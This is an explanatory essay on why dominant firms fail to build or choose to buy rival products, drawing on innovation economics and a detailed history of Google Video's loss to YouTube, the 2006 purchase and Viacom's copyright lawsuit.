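# Why dominant technology firms bought or caught up with rivals in video and search, and what the YouTube purchase suggests about AI

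## Why a dominant firm can fail to build a rival product, and when it pays to buy one

In 2005 Google led web search and had far more money, servers and visitors than YouTube, a start-up founded that year that let anyone post videos. Google's own video site still lost to YouTube, and in October 2006 Google agreed to buy YouTube for $1.65 billion.

Economists and management scholars have studied contests between dominant firms and newer rivals for decades, mostly in older industries. An incumbent is a firm that already leads a market when a new product arrives, and an entrant is a newer firm that challenges it. The incumbent can build its own version of the new product, buy the entrant, or do nothing, which is more common than one might expect. Which option makes sense depends partly on how users choose between services.

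### What keeps users where they are

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. The effect can work within one group, as in a messaging app that is useless to its first user and improves with every friend who joins. It can also work between two groups, such as people who upload videos and people who watch them. Uploaders want viewers and viewers want videos, so growth in either group attracts more of the other. A platform is a service whose value comes largely from connecting such groups.

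A network effect can outweigh a better product. An uploader choosing between a site with a million viewers and one with fifty thousand will pick the larger site, even if the smaller one has a sharper picture. The new video then gives viewers another reason to visit the larger site. Money and servers help a latecomer only to the extent that they draw people away from the larger site, so Google's advantages predicted the outcome less well than they seem to.

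Multi-homing, the use of two or more competing services at the same time, makes the leader less safe. If uploaders post every clip to both sites, the smaller one no longer lacks videos. Multi-homing is easy for viewers, since a second site is a click away. It is harder for someone who has spent two years building up followers on one service. Those followers are part of that person's switching cost, which is what a user loses in time, data, contacts or habit by moving. A default, the service that a device or browser uses unless the user changes the setting, also keeps people on one service, because many never change it even though doing so may take only ten seconds.

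Switching costs also affect a firm's incentive to improve its product. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argued that firms innovate when better value would win or protect profitable sales. If customers face high switching costs, few sales can change hands and the incentive is weak. High switching costs therefore protect an incumbent in its home market but work against it when it arrives late in a market where an entrant already has the users.

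The incumbent usually has complementary assets, which are the things a product needs to make money besides the invention itself, such as servers, advertisers and distribution. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) uses them to explain why inventors so often profit little from their inventions. When imitation is easy, the money may go to the owners of these assets. On that view, a large firm can let others take the risk of inventing, copy what works, and use its sales force to win.

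A dominant firm can copy a platform's features in months, but it can't copy the user base. The newer company that built the platform has those users but may have no way to make money from them, while the dominant firm has advertisers and servers. Each has what the other lacks, which is already a fair argument for a purchase.

### Less reason to invent, or more

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason to expect incumbents to be slow to innovate. Gilbert (2006) retells the argument in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation. A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would earn with the innovation minus the profit it would earn without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new product would earn 120 for whoever owned it and make the old product worthless. An incumbent already earning 100 from the old product would gain only 20, while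 a newcomer with no existing profit would gain the full 120. If development costs 50, only the newcomer has a reason to go ahead. Businesses usually call this cannibalisation. Economists call it the replacement effect, because most of what the incumbent would earn replaces profit it already had.

In Arrow's example, the incumbent keeps its 100 if it does nothing. Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent on the new technology, and whoever spends more gets it. If the incumbent loses, it has to share the market, so it is bidding to stay a monopolist, while the entrant is bidding only for a place in a competitive market. Two competing firms usually earn less in total than one monopolist would, so the incumbent can afford to spend more than the entrant. This pre-emption argument gives the incumbent the stronger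 incentive to acquire the new technology, the opposite of Arrow's conclusion.

The argument also depends on four conditions, which Gilbert lists: the biggest spender is nearly certain to win, the patent shuts out everyone else, there is no other route into the market, and the incumbent has no competitors in the old product. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum relaxed the first condition with a model in which spending makes a discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In that model, if the invention is good enough to make the old technology irrelevant, the incumbent again invests less than the entrant, because it is in no hurry to replace its own profits while no rival looks close.

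The replacement effect is strongest when the new product completely replaces the old one. Where the old product remains a close substitute, Gilbert notes that, with plausible numbers, the incumbent can invest more than twice as much as the entrant. An incumbent may also gain by selling the old and new products side by side to different customers, which an entrant with only the new one can't do.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) tried to measure the effects of cannibalisation and pre-emption by fitting a model of competing firms to data on hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents innovated less than entrants, despite strong reasons to pre-empt them and a substantial cost advantage. Cannibalisation accounted for at least 57 percent of the gap.

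That supports Arrow, but only in one industry, where smaller drives ended up replacing larger ones. It doesn't carry over easily to Google in 2005. Google made its money from advertising next to search results, and a video site would have taken very little of that away, so fear of cannibalisation is a poor explanation for why Google lost the video market.

### What an entrant is worth, and to whom

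An incumbent that didn't invent a product can still buy the firm that did. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, points out that the pre-emption result assumes patent rights can't be sold. If they can be, entrants that are more efficient at developing the technology always win the race, and the incumbent can buy what they develop instead of trying to outspend them.

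What should it pay? Suppose the profits look like this:

| | Incumbent | Entrant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent alone | 100 | none | 100 |
| Both compete | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The entrant is worth 20 to its owners as an independent company but up to 40 to the incumbent, because buying it restores the incumbent's profit from 60 to 100. Any price between 20 and 40 leaves both sides better off than competing. At a price of 30, for instance, the owners get 10 more than their company would have earned, and the incumbent keeps 70 instead of 60.

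The 20 they share is the gap between the monopoly profit and the two firms' combined profit. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, treat a sale to the incumbent as natural for this reason. At least some of that 20 probably comes from customers, who lose the benefit of the two firms competing for them, which is why competition authorities care about such deals.

An outside bidder, such as a large firm from a neighbouring market with its own advertisers, might offer 30. The entrant's owners would then refuse an offer of 25 from the incumbent, which they would have accepted before. The outside offer becomes the minimum, so the range of possible prices shrinks from 20–40 to 30–40.

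If the outsider offers 45, a bid of 46 may still make sense for the incumbent, even though the entrant earns only 20 on its own. The entrant was worth 40 to the incumbent when the alternative was competing with it as an independent company. With the outsider's advertisers, the entrant might cut the incumbent's profit to 45 instead of 60, so losing the auction would cost the incumbent 55. Economists would call this a pre-emptive purchase, because the incumbent buys partly to stop the entrant from becoming a rival or being bought by another company.

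This calculation assumes that buying the entrant brings back the full 100. If another start-up can open next month and bring the incumbent down to 60 again, the incumbent has paid up to 40 for one month without competition. In the patent model, the patent prevents this. On a platform, network effects partly prevent it, because the next start-up can write similar software but begins with no users. Network effects give less protection where users can easily use several platforms at once.

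These calculations also include only the threat from the entrant. A buyer with servers and advertisers might run the entrant's product far better than its founders could. Suppose the two firms barely compete, and the entrant would earn 45 under the incumbent's ownership instead of 20. Paying 35 would then be a good deal even though the purchase removes almost no competition. An incumbent protecting its monopoly, as in the first example, could also pay 35, so an outsider can't tell the buyer's motive from the price alone. The motive may be clearer if the buyer then shuts the product down, which economists call a killer acquisition.

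### Capable firms that still get it wrong

None of this arithmetic explains why a firm that wants to build the new product, and has the engineers to do it, should fail.

The best-known answer, from Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), also started with disk drives. Christensen distinguished sustaining technologies, which improve a product in ways existing customers value, from disruptive ones, which are worse by those customers' standards but have other qualities that a new group of customers wants. Established drive makers led in every sustaining change, including very difficult and expensive ones, while entrants led in the disruptive changes.

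In the late 1970s the established disk-drive firms sold 14-inch drives to makers of mainframe computers. Several start-ups then brought out 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes and had no use for the smaller drives, so the start-ups sold to minicomputer makers, who needed small drives and would pay more per megabyte for them. The capacity of 8-inch drives then grew by more than 40 percent a year, and by the mid-1980s they were good enough for the cheaper mainframes. Two-thirds of the 14-inch firms never launched an 8-inch model. The others launched theirs about two years late, and eventually every 14-inch maker left the industry.

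The 8-inch drives that established firms did launch in 1981 performed about as well as the entrants', so engineering wasn't the problem. Christensen argues that these firms failed because they listened to their customers, who truthfully said they didn't want the new drive.

Christensen and Igami studied the same industry but emphasise different explanations. Christensen doubted that cannibalisation was an unavoidable problem, because the new drives first sold to new kinds of customer. Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, showed customers a working 3.5-inch prototype in early 1985, got a lukewarm response and cancelled the project. It shipped 3.5-inch drives in 1988, largely to its old desktop customers, and by then they were competing with its own products. Waiting this long can cause the cannibalisation an incumbent feared, so the two explanations may overlap more than they conflict.

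The serious problem is how far the theory applies beyond disk drives. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) describes a test by King and Baljir Baatartogtokh, who asked about 80 experts whether the theory's premises held in the 77 examples from Christensen's first two books. The theory requires that established firms had improved their products beyond what mainstream customers wanted, but the experts said this had not happened in nearly 80 percent of the cases. In almost 40 percent, the established firms lacked the ability to respond, and in almost 40 percent, no disruptive entrant displaced them. Seven of the 77 cases fitted every part of the theory.

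This result damages the theory, especially because the cases were Christensen's own. When experts on a case disagreed, the researchers even counted the answer that favoured the theory, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*. But the premise that lowered the score most was that products had outrun most customers' needs, and asking people to recall whether that was true decades earlier gives weak evidence. King accepts that disruption as Christensen described it sometimes happens. It can't be the default explanation whenever a big firm loses.

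King also uses Kodak to question whether the new market is always worth winning. Kodak once held 28 percent of the North American market for digital cameras but still went bankrupt. Repeat sales of film had made photography so profitable, and digital cameras don't use film.

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) offers a different explanation, which better fits a firm with plenty of good engineers. It concerns new products that keep the familiar components but connect them in a new way. Its example is a company that makes large ceiling fans and has to respond to a portable fan. The portable fan still has a blade, a motor and a control system. But the motor now sits in the room next to the blade, and its size affects the weight of the housing and how much air the fan can move, in ways that nobody at the company has had to think about.

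Over the years such a company has organised itself around the old design. Its motor and blade groups know what to tell each other and what they can safely ignore, and they first try the fixes that worked last time. These habits save a great deal of effort while the design stays the same. When the design changes, the same habits lead the engineers to overlook evidence that something is different, and the two groups keep talking about the wrong things. A rearrangement of familiar parts is harder for them to notice than a wholly new technology, because it looks like something they already understand.

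In the mid-1950s, the American electronics company RCA had a prototype of a portable transistor radio but saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such radios, for years using technology it licensed from RCA, and RCA struggled to match them. Henderson and Clark also studied the industry that makes machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It went through four changes of this type, and each time a new entrant took the lead.

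They were writing about manufactured goods, so applying the idea to a website is somewhat speculative, but it seems to fit Google's case. Google knew how to store files, deliver them quickly and search through them. A site for strangers' home videos needs all of those skills, but combined to serve people who want to post, share and comment, and a company organised around search might overlook some of what those people need.

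An incumbent that faces a successful entrant can buy a company or copy the entrant's product, and either approach can succeed or fail. Google succeeded by buying YouTube. Yahoo, the leading web portal of the late 1990s, bought search companies but still lost to Google. Instagram succeeded with Stories, the disappearing posts it copied from Snapchat. Google failed at copying twice, first with its video site and then with Google+, the social network it built to compete with Facebook.

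## Google Video against YouTube, 2005 to 2006

Google Video opened on 25 January 2005 as a search engine for television. Visitors typed a phrase, and Google looked for it in the transcripts of TV programmes. Some broadcasters let Google show the programme itself, while for others visitors saw still pictures and captions. Google had made its name by searching what other people published, so this was a natural place to start. In April Google began asking the public to send in their own videos, and Google Video became a hosting site as well.

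Chad Hurley, Steve Chen and Jawed Karim, who had worked together at PayPal, founded YouTube in February 2005. Their first idea, a video dating site, failed. According to YouTube's *Defendants' Local Rule 56.1 Statement of Material Facts*, filed later in a copyright case, the founders opened a test version for sharing personal videos on 23 April and officially launched the site on 14 December.

Google entered online video on time but then did very little, as Fortt (2006) noted in *Cost of failure for Google Video* on the day Google announced that it was buying YouTube.

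YouTube, meanwhile, grew extremely fast:

| | Videos watched per day | Videos uploaded per day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | about 100,000 | not known |
| December 2005 | nearly 2.5 million | about 6,000 |
| February 2006 | about 15 million | 20,000 to 25,000 |
| July 2006 | about 97 million | about 68,000 |

The September figure comes from an email by Chen, and the February viewing figure comes from YouTube's blog. Viacom, the media company that brought the copyright case, quoted both in court (Viacom, 2010). The December and July figures come from YouTube's own statement, with the monthly totals for July divided by 31 to give daily averages.

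In January 2006, Google opened a video store that sold and rented downloads, including programmes from CBS, basketball games from the NBA, music videos from Sony BMG and the interview show *Charlie Rose*. Google closed the store in August 2007. Customers lost access to the videos they had bought and received credit for Google's payment service. Google stopped accepting uploads to Google Video in 2009 and shut the hosting service in 2012, moving the remaining videos to YouTube.

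### From upload to audience

Following a single clip through Google Video and YouTube shows differences that a one-line description of the sites would miss. Suppose that in early 2006 someone had a two-minute video of a friend falling off a skateboard.

To upload a video to YouTube, a user created an account, chose the file and clicked a button. YouTube's computers then converted the file and put it on the site automatically. Google Video users could upload files under 100 megabytes through the website but had to install a separate program for anything larger. YouTube didn't accept files over 100 megabytes, and from March 2006 it also capped most users' videos at ten minutes. The cap can't have hurt YouTube much, since Americans watched an average of 2.6 minutes per online video in January 2007, according to comScore (2007), a firm that measures internet audiences.

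The bigger difference from YouTube came after the upload, when Google Video put each new clip in a queue. Nobody else could watch it until an employee had checked several still images from it for pornography, violence and copyright violations. In June 2006 the manager of the review team told a colleague that her staff caught around 10 percent of uploads, about nine-tenths of them over copyright. So roughly nine out of ten uploads were held up for a check that found nothing wrong. In May 2006 Google started giving uploaders a link to their own video before the review, but everyone else still had to wait.

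YouTube's founders and staff did remove some videos by hand, and the company disputed that it had never screened anything in advance. But review didn't normally delay a new clip. A delay might not matter for the skateboarding video, but it matters a great deal for a game-winning basketball shot, because people will look for it that evening and post it wherever they can.

YouTube's videos were also easier to play at first, because YouTube converted uploads into formats that an ordinary browser could play. Google built its early browser player on code from VLC, an open-source media player, and later switched to Flash, the software that most browsers then used for video. The switch closed much of the gap for free clips, but downloads were still awkward. Anyone who downloaded a video for Google's own player got a small pointer file, which then fetched the real video in a format that common players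 such as Windows Media Player couldn't open without changes.

From July 2005, YouTube let users embed its videos by copying a short piece of code into another web page, where the video would then play. Google Video offered this too, but YouTube benefited enormously because users of MySpace, then a hugely popular social network, put YouTube clips on their profiles. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube & MySpace Dominate 65% of Video Search Market* reported that MySpace supplied more than 20 percent of YouTube's traffic in February and March 2006. Each embedded clip also introduced YouTube to a new group of friends at no cost to the company.

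YouTube's own site gave visitors plenty of reasons to stay. The founders added a page of top videos in July 2005, star ratings in August, and playlists and subscriptions in October. By December the site was also showing comments and suggesting other videos. Suggestions gave viewers something to watch next, and subscriptions made it harder for uploaders to move to another site. Karim had explained the thinking to the other founders in June 2005. He wrote that to get lots of people to come back, they had to aim at those who would never upload a video, because those people would spend their time watching.

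Everything on YouTube was free to watch. Google Video mixed free clips with paid programmes, which it copy-protected.

### How far ahead YouTube was

Most of the figures that newspapers and blogs quoted in 2006 came from Hitwise, a firm that estimated each site's share of visits. Will Video for Food's *Video Sharing Sites* says Hitwise used internet providers' data on about 15 million American users. The press often misleadingly called the figures shares of "video search", though Hitwise was counting visits to video sites.

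Charny (2006) reported in *Video Search* that YouTube had a share of nearly 43 percent in the week ending 20 May 2006, with MySpace second and Google Video fifth. eWeek (2006) put Google Video's share at 4.97 percent in July. Google then added a link to Google Video on its home page, one of the most visited pages in the world, and the video site's share roughly doubled.

| Share of visits, percent | YouTube | MySpace | Google Video | MSN |
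|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | 45.46 | 22.99 | 10.25 | 6.06 |
| Week to 16 September 2006 | 46.11 | 20.86 | 11.20 | 7.09 |
| May 2007 | 60.2 | 16.08 | 7.81 | 2.08 |

The last row comes from World Screen's *YouTube Outranks All Video-Sharing Rivals*, which also used Hitwise data, though the set of sites may have changed between the two years. By then Google owned YouTube and had little reason to promote Google Video, so the fall from 11 to 8 percent is weak evidence of what an independent Google Video would have achieved.

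comScore put YouTube's worldwide audience at 72.1 million people at the time of the sale, according to Fortt. For January 2007 it counted 7.2 billion video streams and downloads in the United States, of which Google's sites, by then including YouTube, supplied 1.17 billion (about 16 percent). That share suggests a much weaker position than Hitwise's figures do, but comScore's total included video of every kind across the internet. comScore also credited an embedded clip to the site that supplied it. A count of visits to youtube.com would miss someone who watched the same clip on a MySpace page, so Hitwise probably understated how much people used YouTube.

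Fortune's *YouTube MySpace grabbing most of the video growth Yahoos in trouble* (2006) estimated that Google and YouTube together would reach about three times as many Americans as Microsoft's video site. By Hitwise's count of visits in September, the ratio was about eight to one. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap was probably wider in visits because many people came across Microsoft's videos through its popular web portal, MSN, and didn't come back very often.

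Session length, the average time a visitor spends on a site, is harder to interpret because YouTube had a large lead over MySpace but almost none over Yahoo. In one week that spring, sessions averaged 13 minutes 20 seconds on YouTube and 4 minutes 41 seconds on MySpace's video pages. Malik (2006), in *You Tube vs Yahoo*, gave Hitwise averages for April of 15 minutes 33 seconds for YouTube and 15 minutes 13 seconds for Yahoo Video. Yet in the three months to late May, YouTube's share of internet visits rose 110 percent and Yahoo Video's only 22 percent. YouTube's advantage over Yahoo therefore had more to do with attracting people and bringing them back than with keeping them on the site.

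### The argument inside Google

Viacom, which owned MTV, Comedy Central and Paramount Pictures, sued YouTube and Google in 2007, and the case made public many internal emails and presentations. Viacom chose which ones to quote. It was trying to prove that both companies knew about piracy on YouTube and meant to profit from it, so it had little reason to quote emails about upload buttons. In a later filing, Viacom (2010) set YouTube's answers beside its own claims, so readers can compare the two interpretations.

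Much of the argument concerned the safe harbour, a US copyright rule that YouTube relied on. The rule protects a site that hosts users' uploads if the site meets conditions such as removing infringing files when notified. Google Video had gone further and tried to catch infringing videos before anyone saw them.

NBC broadcast a comedy rap called "Lazy Sunday" on *Saturday Night Live* in December 2005, and users uploaded copies to both Google Video and YouTube. Google Video took it down, but YouTube left it up. In January 2006 Peter Chane, a senior product manager at Google Video, told a colleague that this was a problem, because NBC was giving the clip away on its own site and didn't seem to care that it was online. Chane thought Google's policy might need "some recalibration". In early February NBC asked YouTube to remove the clip. YouTube told its users on 16 February that it was complying,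 after hosting one of the most talked-about videos on the internet for about two months.

Chane added that YouTube had an advantage because it wasn't the target that Google was. Google was rich, so it had more to lose in a lawsuit, and it also wanted the studios to sell programmes through its store. YouTube had no profits or studio partners to protect. The economic models of innovation leave out this disadvantage of being an incumbent.

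By May 2006 YouTube was far ahead in users, videos and viewing, which neither side in the lawsuit disputed. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, wrote that falling behind YouTube was his main concern. Staff preparing for a strategy meeting about it disagreed sharply. In a presentation dated 9 May, the Google Video team said YouTube's business depended on pirated content and advised Google to win "by improving features and user experience", rather than by becoming a "rogue enabler" of content theft. A few days later David Eun, the vice president in charge of deals with media companies, told Schmidt about a heated debate over whether to relax the copyright rules to gain traffic. Eun wanted to beat YouTube, but thought there were limits to what Google should do to win.

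Chane was apparently on the other side. Eun reported that Chane wanted to give up on Google's copyright standards, though Chane later testified that this was unfair. By his account, he wanted to stop checking videos in advance because the checks were inaccurate, couldn't keep up with growth and annoyed users. In June another product manager, Ethan Anderson, circulated ten reasons to keep screening. He argued that Google ought to be able to win on features, technology and its relationships with advertisers, and that a site full of pirated material would make it harder to sign deals with studios. Eun told a colleague that he and the co-founder Sergey Brin opposed the change and that Schmidt supported it. Schmidt testified that he hadn't taken part in the debate.

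Around 1 September 2006, Google Video stopped screening clips shorter than 11 minutes. It asked users to flag offensive videos and gave copyright owners a tool for removing their own. Google's lawyers said the company had learned that advance screening didn't work well. Viacom called this an excuse made up for the lawsuit and said Google made the change because it was losing to YouTube. Both explanations could easily be true, since a manager who sees users leave because of a slow review queue has both practical and commercial reasons to end it.

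YouTube objected to Viacom's reading of nearly all these documents. Its lawyers pointed out that the phrase "rogue enabler" was already in quotation marks in the presentation, and that Viacom had cited several drafts of the same slides as if they were separate statements. They also said that the Google Video team believed YouTube was obeying the law and questioned only whether its business could last, and that the team had no way of knowing which clips the owners had allowed. The last objection is strong because media companies were quietly using YouTube for publicity. According to YouTube's statement, Viacom itself uploaded thousands of promotional videos and took steps to hide where some of them came from.

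The documents are good evidence of what people at Google believed and argued about, but weaker evidence of why millions of users preferred YouTube, because Google's staff were outside YouTube and could only guess at the reasons.

### Why Google Video lost

There are at least five explanations for why YouTube beat Google Video: YouTube was easier to use, it had a looser copyright policy, it benefited from network effects, Google focused too much on studios, and YouTube was lucky. These could all be true.

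The Google Video team gave some support to the first two before there was a lawsuit. In a draft for the May 2006 strategy meeting, it listed the reasons for YouTube's growth. Viacom quoted one of them, a "liberal copyright policy", but YouTube's lawyers pointed out that the same list included effortless uploading, simple viewing and easy ways to find and share videos. An information sheet prepared at Google for the co-founder Larry Page gave a similar mix of reasons, with copyright last. Google's staff had good reason to blame piracy for their defeat, which makes their emphasis on the product more credible.

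Copyrighted clips brought in viewers. In September 2005 Chen told the other founders that removing all the infringing material would cut YouTube from 100,000 views a day to about 20,000. Karim proposed a milder rule, deleting films and whole TV shows but leaving up news, music videos and comedy clips for the time being, and thought it wouldn't reduce views at all. The founders settled on something close to this. That same month they gave users a button for reporting copyrighted videos, then removed it about two weeks later. Hurley worried that user reports would count as notice and make YouTube liable if it didn't act on them.

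Estimates of how much of YouTube was copyrighted varied with who made them and what they counted. A Fox executive said in April 2006 that a survey had found more than 80 percent. The Google employee who passed this on didn't believe it and put the figure at about 5 percent. A YouTube product manager guessed in March that 75 to 80 percent of views came from copyrighted material. Before the purchase, Google looked at 301 randomly chosen viewings and classed 63 percent as either professionally produced or since removed, without checking whether the owners had given permission.

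Some of this disagreement disappears when videos and views are counted separately, because a small share of the videos could have supplied a large share of the viewing. In statistics from May 2007 that Viacom obtained, the average YouTube video had 110 views, while those removed for copyright infringement averaged 765. If 5 percent of videos were infringing and each drew seven times the average audience, they would account for about a third of all viewing. This is a rough illustration, and the result may be too high because copyright owners were more likely to notice popular clips and have them removed.

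"Lazy Sunday" probably mattered less than its fame suggests. YouTube told a potential investor that the clip had received 5 million views in about a month, or roughly 170,000 a day, while the site's total daily views rose from 2.5 million to 15 million. The clip may have introduced many people to YouTube who then stayed, and newspapers wrote about it. But YouTube's daily viewing grew more than sixfold in the five months after the clip came down, so the site can't have depended on it.

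The effects of ease of use and copyright policy in the early months are nearly impossible to separate, because Google's review queue both delayed harmless clips and kept out the ones people most wanted to see. A site with instant uploads and strict copyright rules would have been a good test, but Google Video never had both.

Two changes Google made in late summer 2006 offer a better test, although they came too late to settle the matter. Google put Google Video on its home page in August and stopped screening short clips in September. If the main problem had been that people didn't know about the site, the home page link should have fixed it. Google Video doubled its share, but YouTube's share also rose slightly. Bryant (2006), in *Google Video Passes Yahoo*, noted that Google's audience was older and suggested that Google was adding viewers rather than taking them from YouTube. If the main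 problem had been screening, some uploaders and viewers should have started to switch in September. Google Video gained less than one percentage point by the middle of the month, but two weeks is a very short time for habits to change, and Google agreed to buy YouTube three weeks later.

One would expect that pattern from network effects. By September Google had removed several of the obvious reasons to avoid its site, but YouTube still had far more viewers. Between December 2005 and July 2006, YouTube's uploads rose about elevenfold while its views rose nearly fortyfold. There were about 400 daily views for every new video in December and about 1,400 in July, though some of those views went to older videos, so the real audience for a new one was smaller. Uploaders could expect a bigger audience even though the site was more crowded. They could post to both sites, but that took extra effort,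 and Google's site had far fewer viewers.

Google opened a video site before YouTube was founded, and both companies began accepting videos from the public in spring 2005. In April of that year neither had many videos from users, so network effects can't explain how YouTube first got ahead. *YouTube, Google, and the Rise of Internet Video* (Cool, Seitz and colleagues, 2009), a case study for business students, lists first-mover advantage among the ideas that the contest illustrates, but that fits only if "first" means the first to attract a large crowd.

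How Google used that time may be the better explanation. It began with television transcripts, opened a store for television programmes, and gave a vice president the job of making deals with television companies. In the May 2006 draft, the team complained that getting material directly from the owners took too long, while YouTube had the clips when they were popular. Another presentation from that month described YouTube as pursuing just one part of the market, funny videos made by users. That was a reasonable description at the time, but this was the part that was growing, and a company that thought of video as something to license and index could easily treat it as a sideline. The emails fit Henderson and Clark's account of firms organised around an old design, but they don't prove it, because Google's people did notice YouTube and still couldn't agree on what to do.

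Other companies' failures suggest that Google's choices were not the only reason it fell behind. Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL all had money and huge numbers of visitors, but in May 2007 their video sites together had less than 6 percent of visits. MySpace belonged to News Corporation, one of the largest media companies in the world, and its members had helped to make YouTube popular. When it promoted its own video service, it reached about a fifth of visits and then slipped back. Not all of these companies had Google's review queue or video store, but they all had far fewer uploaders and viewers than YouTube, which again points to network effects as the reason its lead was so hard to reverse. Small companies lost as well, including the video start-up Veoh, which had 0.86 percent of visits.

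Luck is the hardest explanation to test, because the contest happened only once. YouTube depended on a popular social network whose members wanted to decorate their profiles, and on media companies being slow to complain. Its founders didn't foresee how large it would become. In January 2006 Chen told a colleague that he wanted to spend three months building the site up to 20 million views a day, which it reached in February, and then sell it, probably for $250 million to $500 million.

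## The YouTube purchase: price, lawsuits and results

In October 2006, Google agreed to buy YouTube for $1.65 billion in its own shares, more than three times the highest price Chen had expected in January. The payment was worth $1.775 billion when the deal closed on 13 November. Google usually bought small companies to fill gaps in what it offered. As Gaither and Chmielewski (2006) wrote in *Google May Be Vying for Site*, it had never bought a technology company whose product was doing better than a competing Google product.

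### How Google arrived at the price

In *Google*, Sandoval published part of Eric Schmidt's sworn 2009 testimony in the Viacom case. Schmidt said he told Google's board that YouTube was worth around $600 million to $700 million, then asked it to approve $1.65 billion. When Viacom's lawyer asked how he had arrived at his valuation, Schmidt answered, "It's just my judgment." YouTube had very little revenue, but its audience was growing much faster than Google Video's and its owners were willing to sell. Schmidt believed another company would offer far more than YouTube was worth, so Google's price included "a premium for moving quickly".

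According to Viacom, Credit Suisse, the bank advising Google, also gave the board a central valuation in the billions, nearly all of it from advertising that Google could show to YouTube's users. Schmidt's figure of $650 million may describe YouTube's value as a small company with few advertisers, while the bank's describes its value as part of Google. The evidence doesn't establish that Google knowingly overpaid by $1 billion, as many people concluded from Schmidt's testimony.

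Other potential buyers included Microsoft, Yahoo, Viacom and News Corporation, which had all visited YouTube's offices in recent months to ask about buying it, according to the newspaper report quoted in Daring Fireball's *New York Times* (2006). A venture capitalist told TVWeek that Google might be bidding just to make YouTube more expensive for Yahoo.

Viacom's interest came from MTV Networks, its cable television division. In *MTV Networks executives wanted to buy YouTube, court documents show*, Pham quoted an email of 9 July 2006 in which Adam Cahan, the division's head of strategy, called YouTube "a transformative acquisition that we should pursue". The next day Judy McGrath, a senior MTV executive, guessed that Viacom wouldn't buy it. Her colleague Van Toffler complained that getting a $1 million purchase approved took three months and 58 meetings. He was almost certainly talking about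 small deals in general, though Pham concluded from this that Viacom had considered buying YouTube for as little as $1 million.

With rivals like these, a pre-emptive purchase could make sense even at a price far above Schmidt's estimate. As a hypothetical example, if Google expected to gain $1 billion from owning YouTube and to lose $800 million in profit if Yahoo owned it, Google could sensibly pay up to $1.8 billion.

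However, Schmidt testified that he expected a competing offer but did not say he had seen one. In Sequoia Capital's *YouTube ft. Steve Chen*, a podcast by YouTube's main investor, Chen said the founders approached Google's board directly and wanted to move fast and in secret. They feared record companies would rush to sue if they heard about a sale. The process took less than a week, which left other companies little time to bid. Google may have paid the premium partly to finish before an auction could start.

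### What each company lacked

YouTube's most immediate problem was the cost of sending out so much video. It had started with hosting companies that offered 2,000 gigabytes of data transfer per machine because they assumed no customer would use that much. Each time YouTube used up a machine's allowance, it rented another. By early 2006 the hosts couldn't keep up, and YouTube's engineers were spending weekends moving racks of servers into their own data centre.

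Advertising could have paid for this, but copyright law made advertising risky. A site can lose the safe harbour if it earns money directly from infringing videos that it has the right and ability to control. Zahavah Levine, YouTube's first lawyer, worried that any advertising revenue would become evidence against the company. YouTube had about 30 million visitors a month but was nervous about making money from them.

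YouTube also faced pressure from record companies. At a meeting in Los Angeles, lawyers for Universal Music showed YouTube's executives a draft lawsuit, and Hurley agreed to pay a large sum that the company didn't have. Roelof Botha, the Sequoia partner who had invested in YouTube, thought the company would win in court but doubted that it could raise $100 million or $200 million to fight the case.

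Google had data centres, lawyers and hundreds of thousands of advertisers, but it lacked a large community of people uploading and watching videos. More than a year of work on Google Video had failed to create one.

Google tried to reduce the legal risk before it took over. On the day Google announced the purchase, YouTube announced licences with Universal, Sony BMG and the broadcaster CBS. Levine recalled finishing the remaining music deals in three days because Google wanted them signed before closing. A month before the announcement, Universal's chief executive had called YouTube one of the "copyright infringers" that owed his company tens of millions of dollars, as Gaither and Chmielewski (2006) reported in *Google Bets Big on Videos*, but he now praised it as an exciting opportunity. Google also asked YouTube's owners to cover copyright claims of up to 12.5 percent of the price, about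 $206 million, but they resisted and the two sides agreed on less.

Google promised that YouTube would keep its name, founders and separate offices. This helped persuade the founders to sell, and it also made commercial sense because Google was paying mostly for people's habit of going to YouTube. Thousands of other websites also already carried YouTube's player. Merging YouTube into Google Video would have made uploaders rebuild their followings on a site most of them had already passed over.

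Google Video had little purpose after that. Its director, Jennifer Feikin, left in May 2007. Lashinsky (2007) said in *Google Video chief signs out* that her departure had looked likely since the day of the deal. Google wound the service down over the next five years.

YouTube had separate offices, but Google helped direct it. Schmidt told YouTube's managers to aim for a billion views a day, then in early 2008 told them to concentrate on making money instead. Google also sent over some of its best engineers, including Salar Kamangar, who had the idea for AdWords, the system that sells the advertisements beside Google's search results.

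### Viacom's lawsuit

Viacom was discussing a licensing deal with YouTube when Google announced the purchase. Viacom then decided on what it called a "strong arm approach" to get better terms, according to YouTube's *Brief for Defendants-Appellees* (2011). In February 2007 Viacom demanded the removal of about 100,000 clips at once, and YouTube took them down by the next business day. On 13 March Viacom sued YouTube and Google for more than $1 billion.

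Viacom's suit eventually covered 63,497 clips. In May 2007 English football's Premier League and a music publisher filed a similar suit over about 13,500 more. None of the clips were still on the site, so the dispute was about damages for the time they had been there. Viacom said YouTube had set out to profit from infringement, had the power to stop it and chose not to.

YouTube's defence was the safe harbour. To keep its protection, a site must:

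- remove infringing material promptly once it knows about it, or knows facts that make the infringement apparent
- respond promptly to notices from copyright owners
- earn nothing directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control
- close the accounts of repeat infringers.

YouTube doesn't have to search for infringing videos. Its staff knew the site contained many of them, so the case depended on whether that general knowledge was enough for YouTube to lose its legal protection, or whether staff had to know about particular clips.

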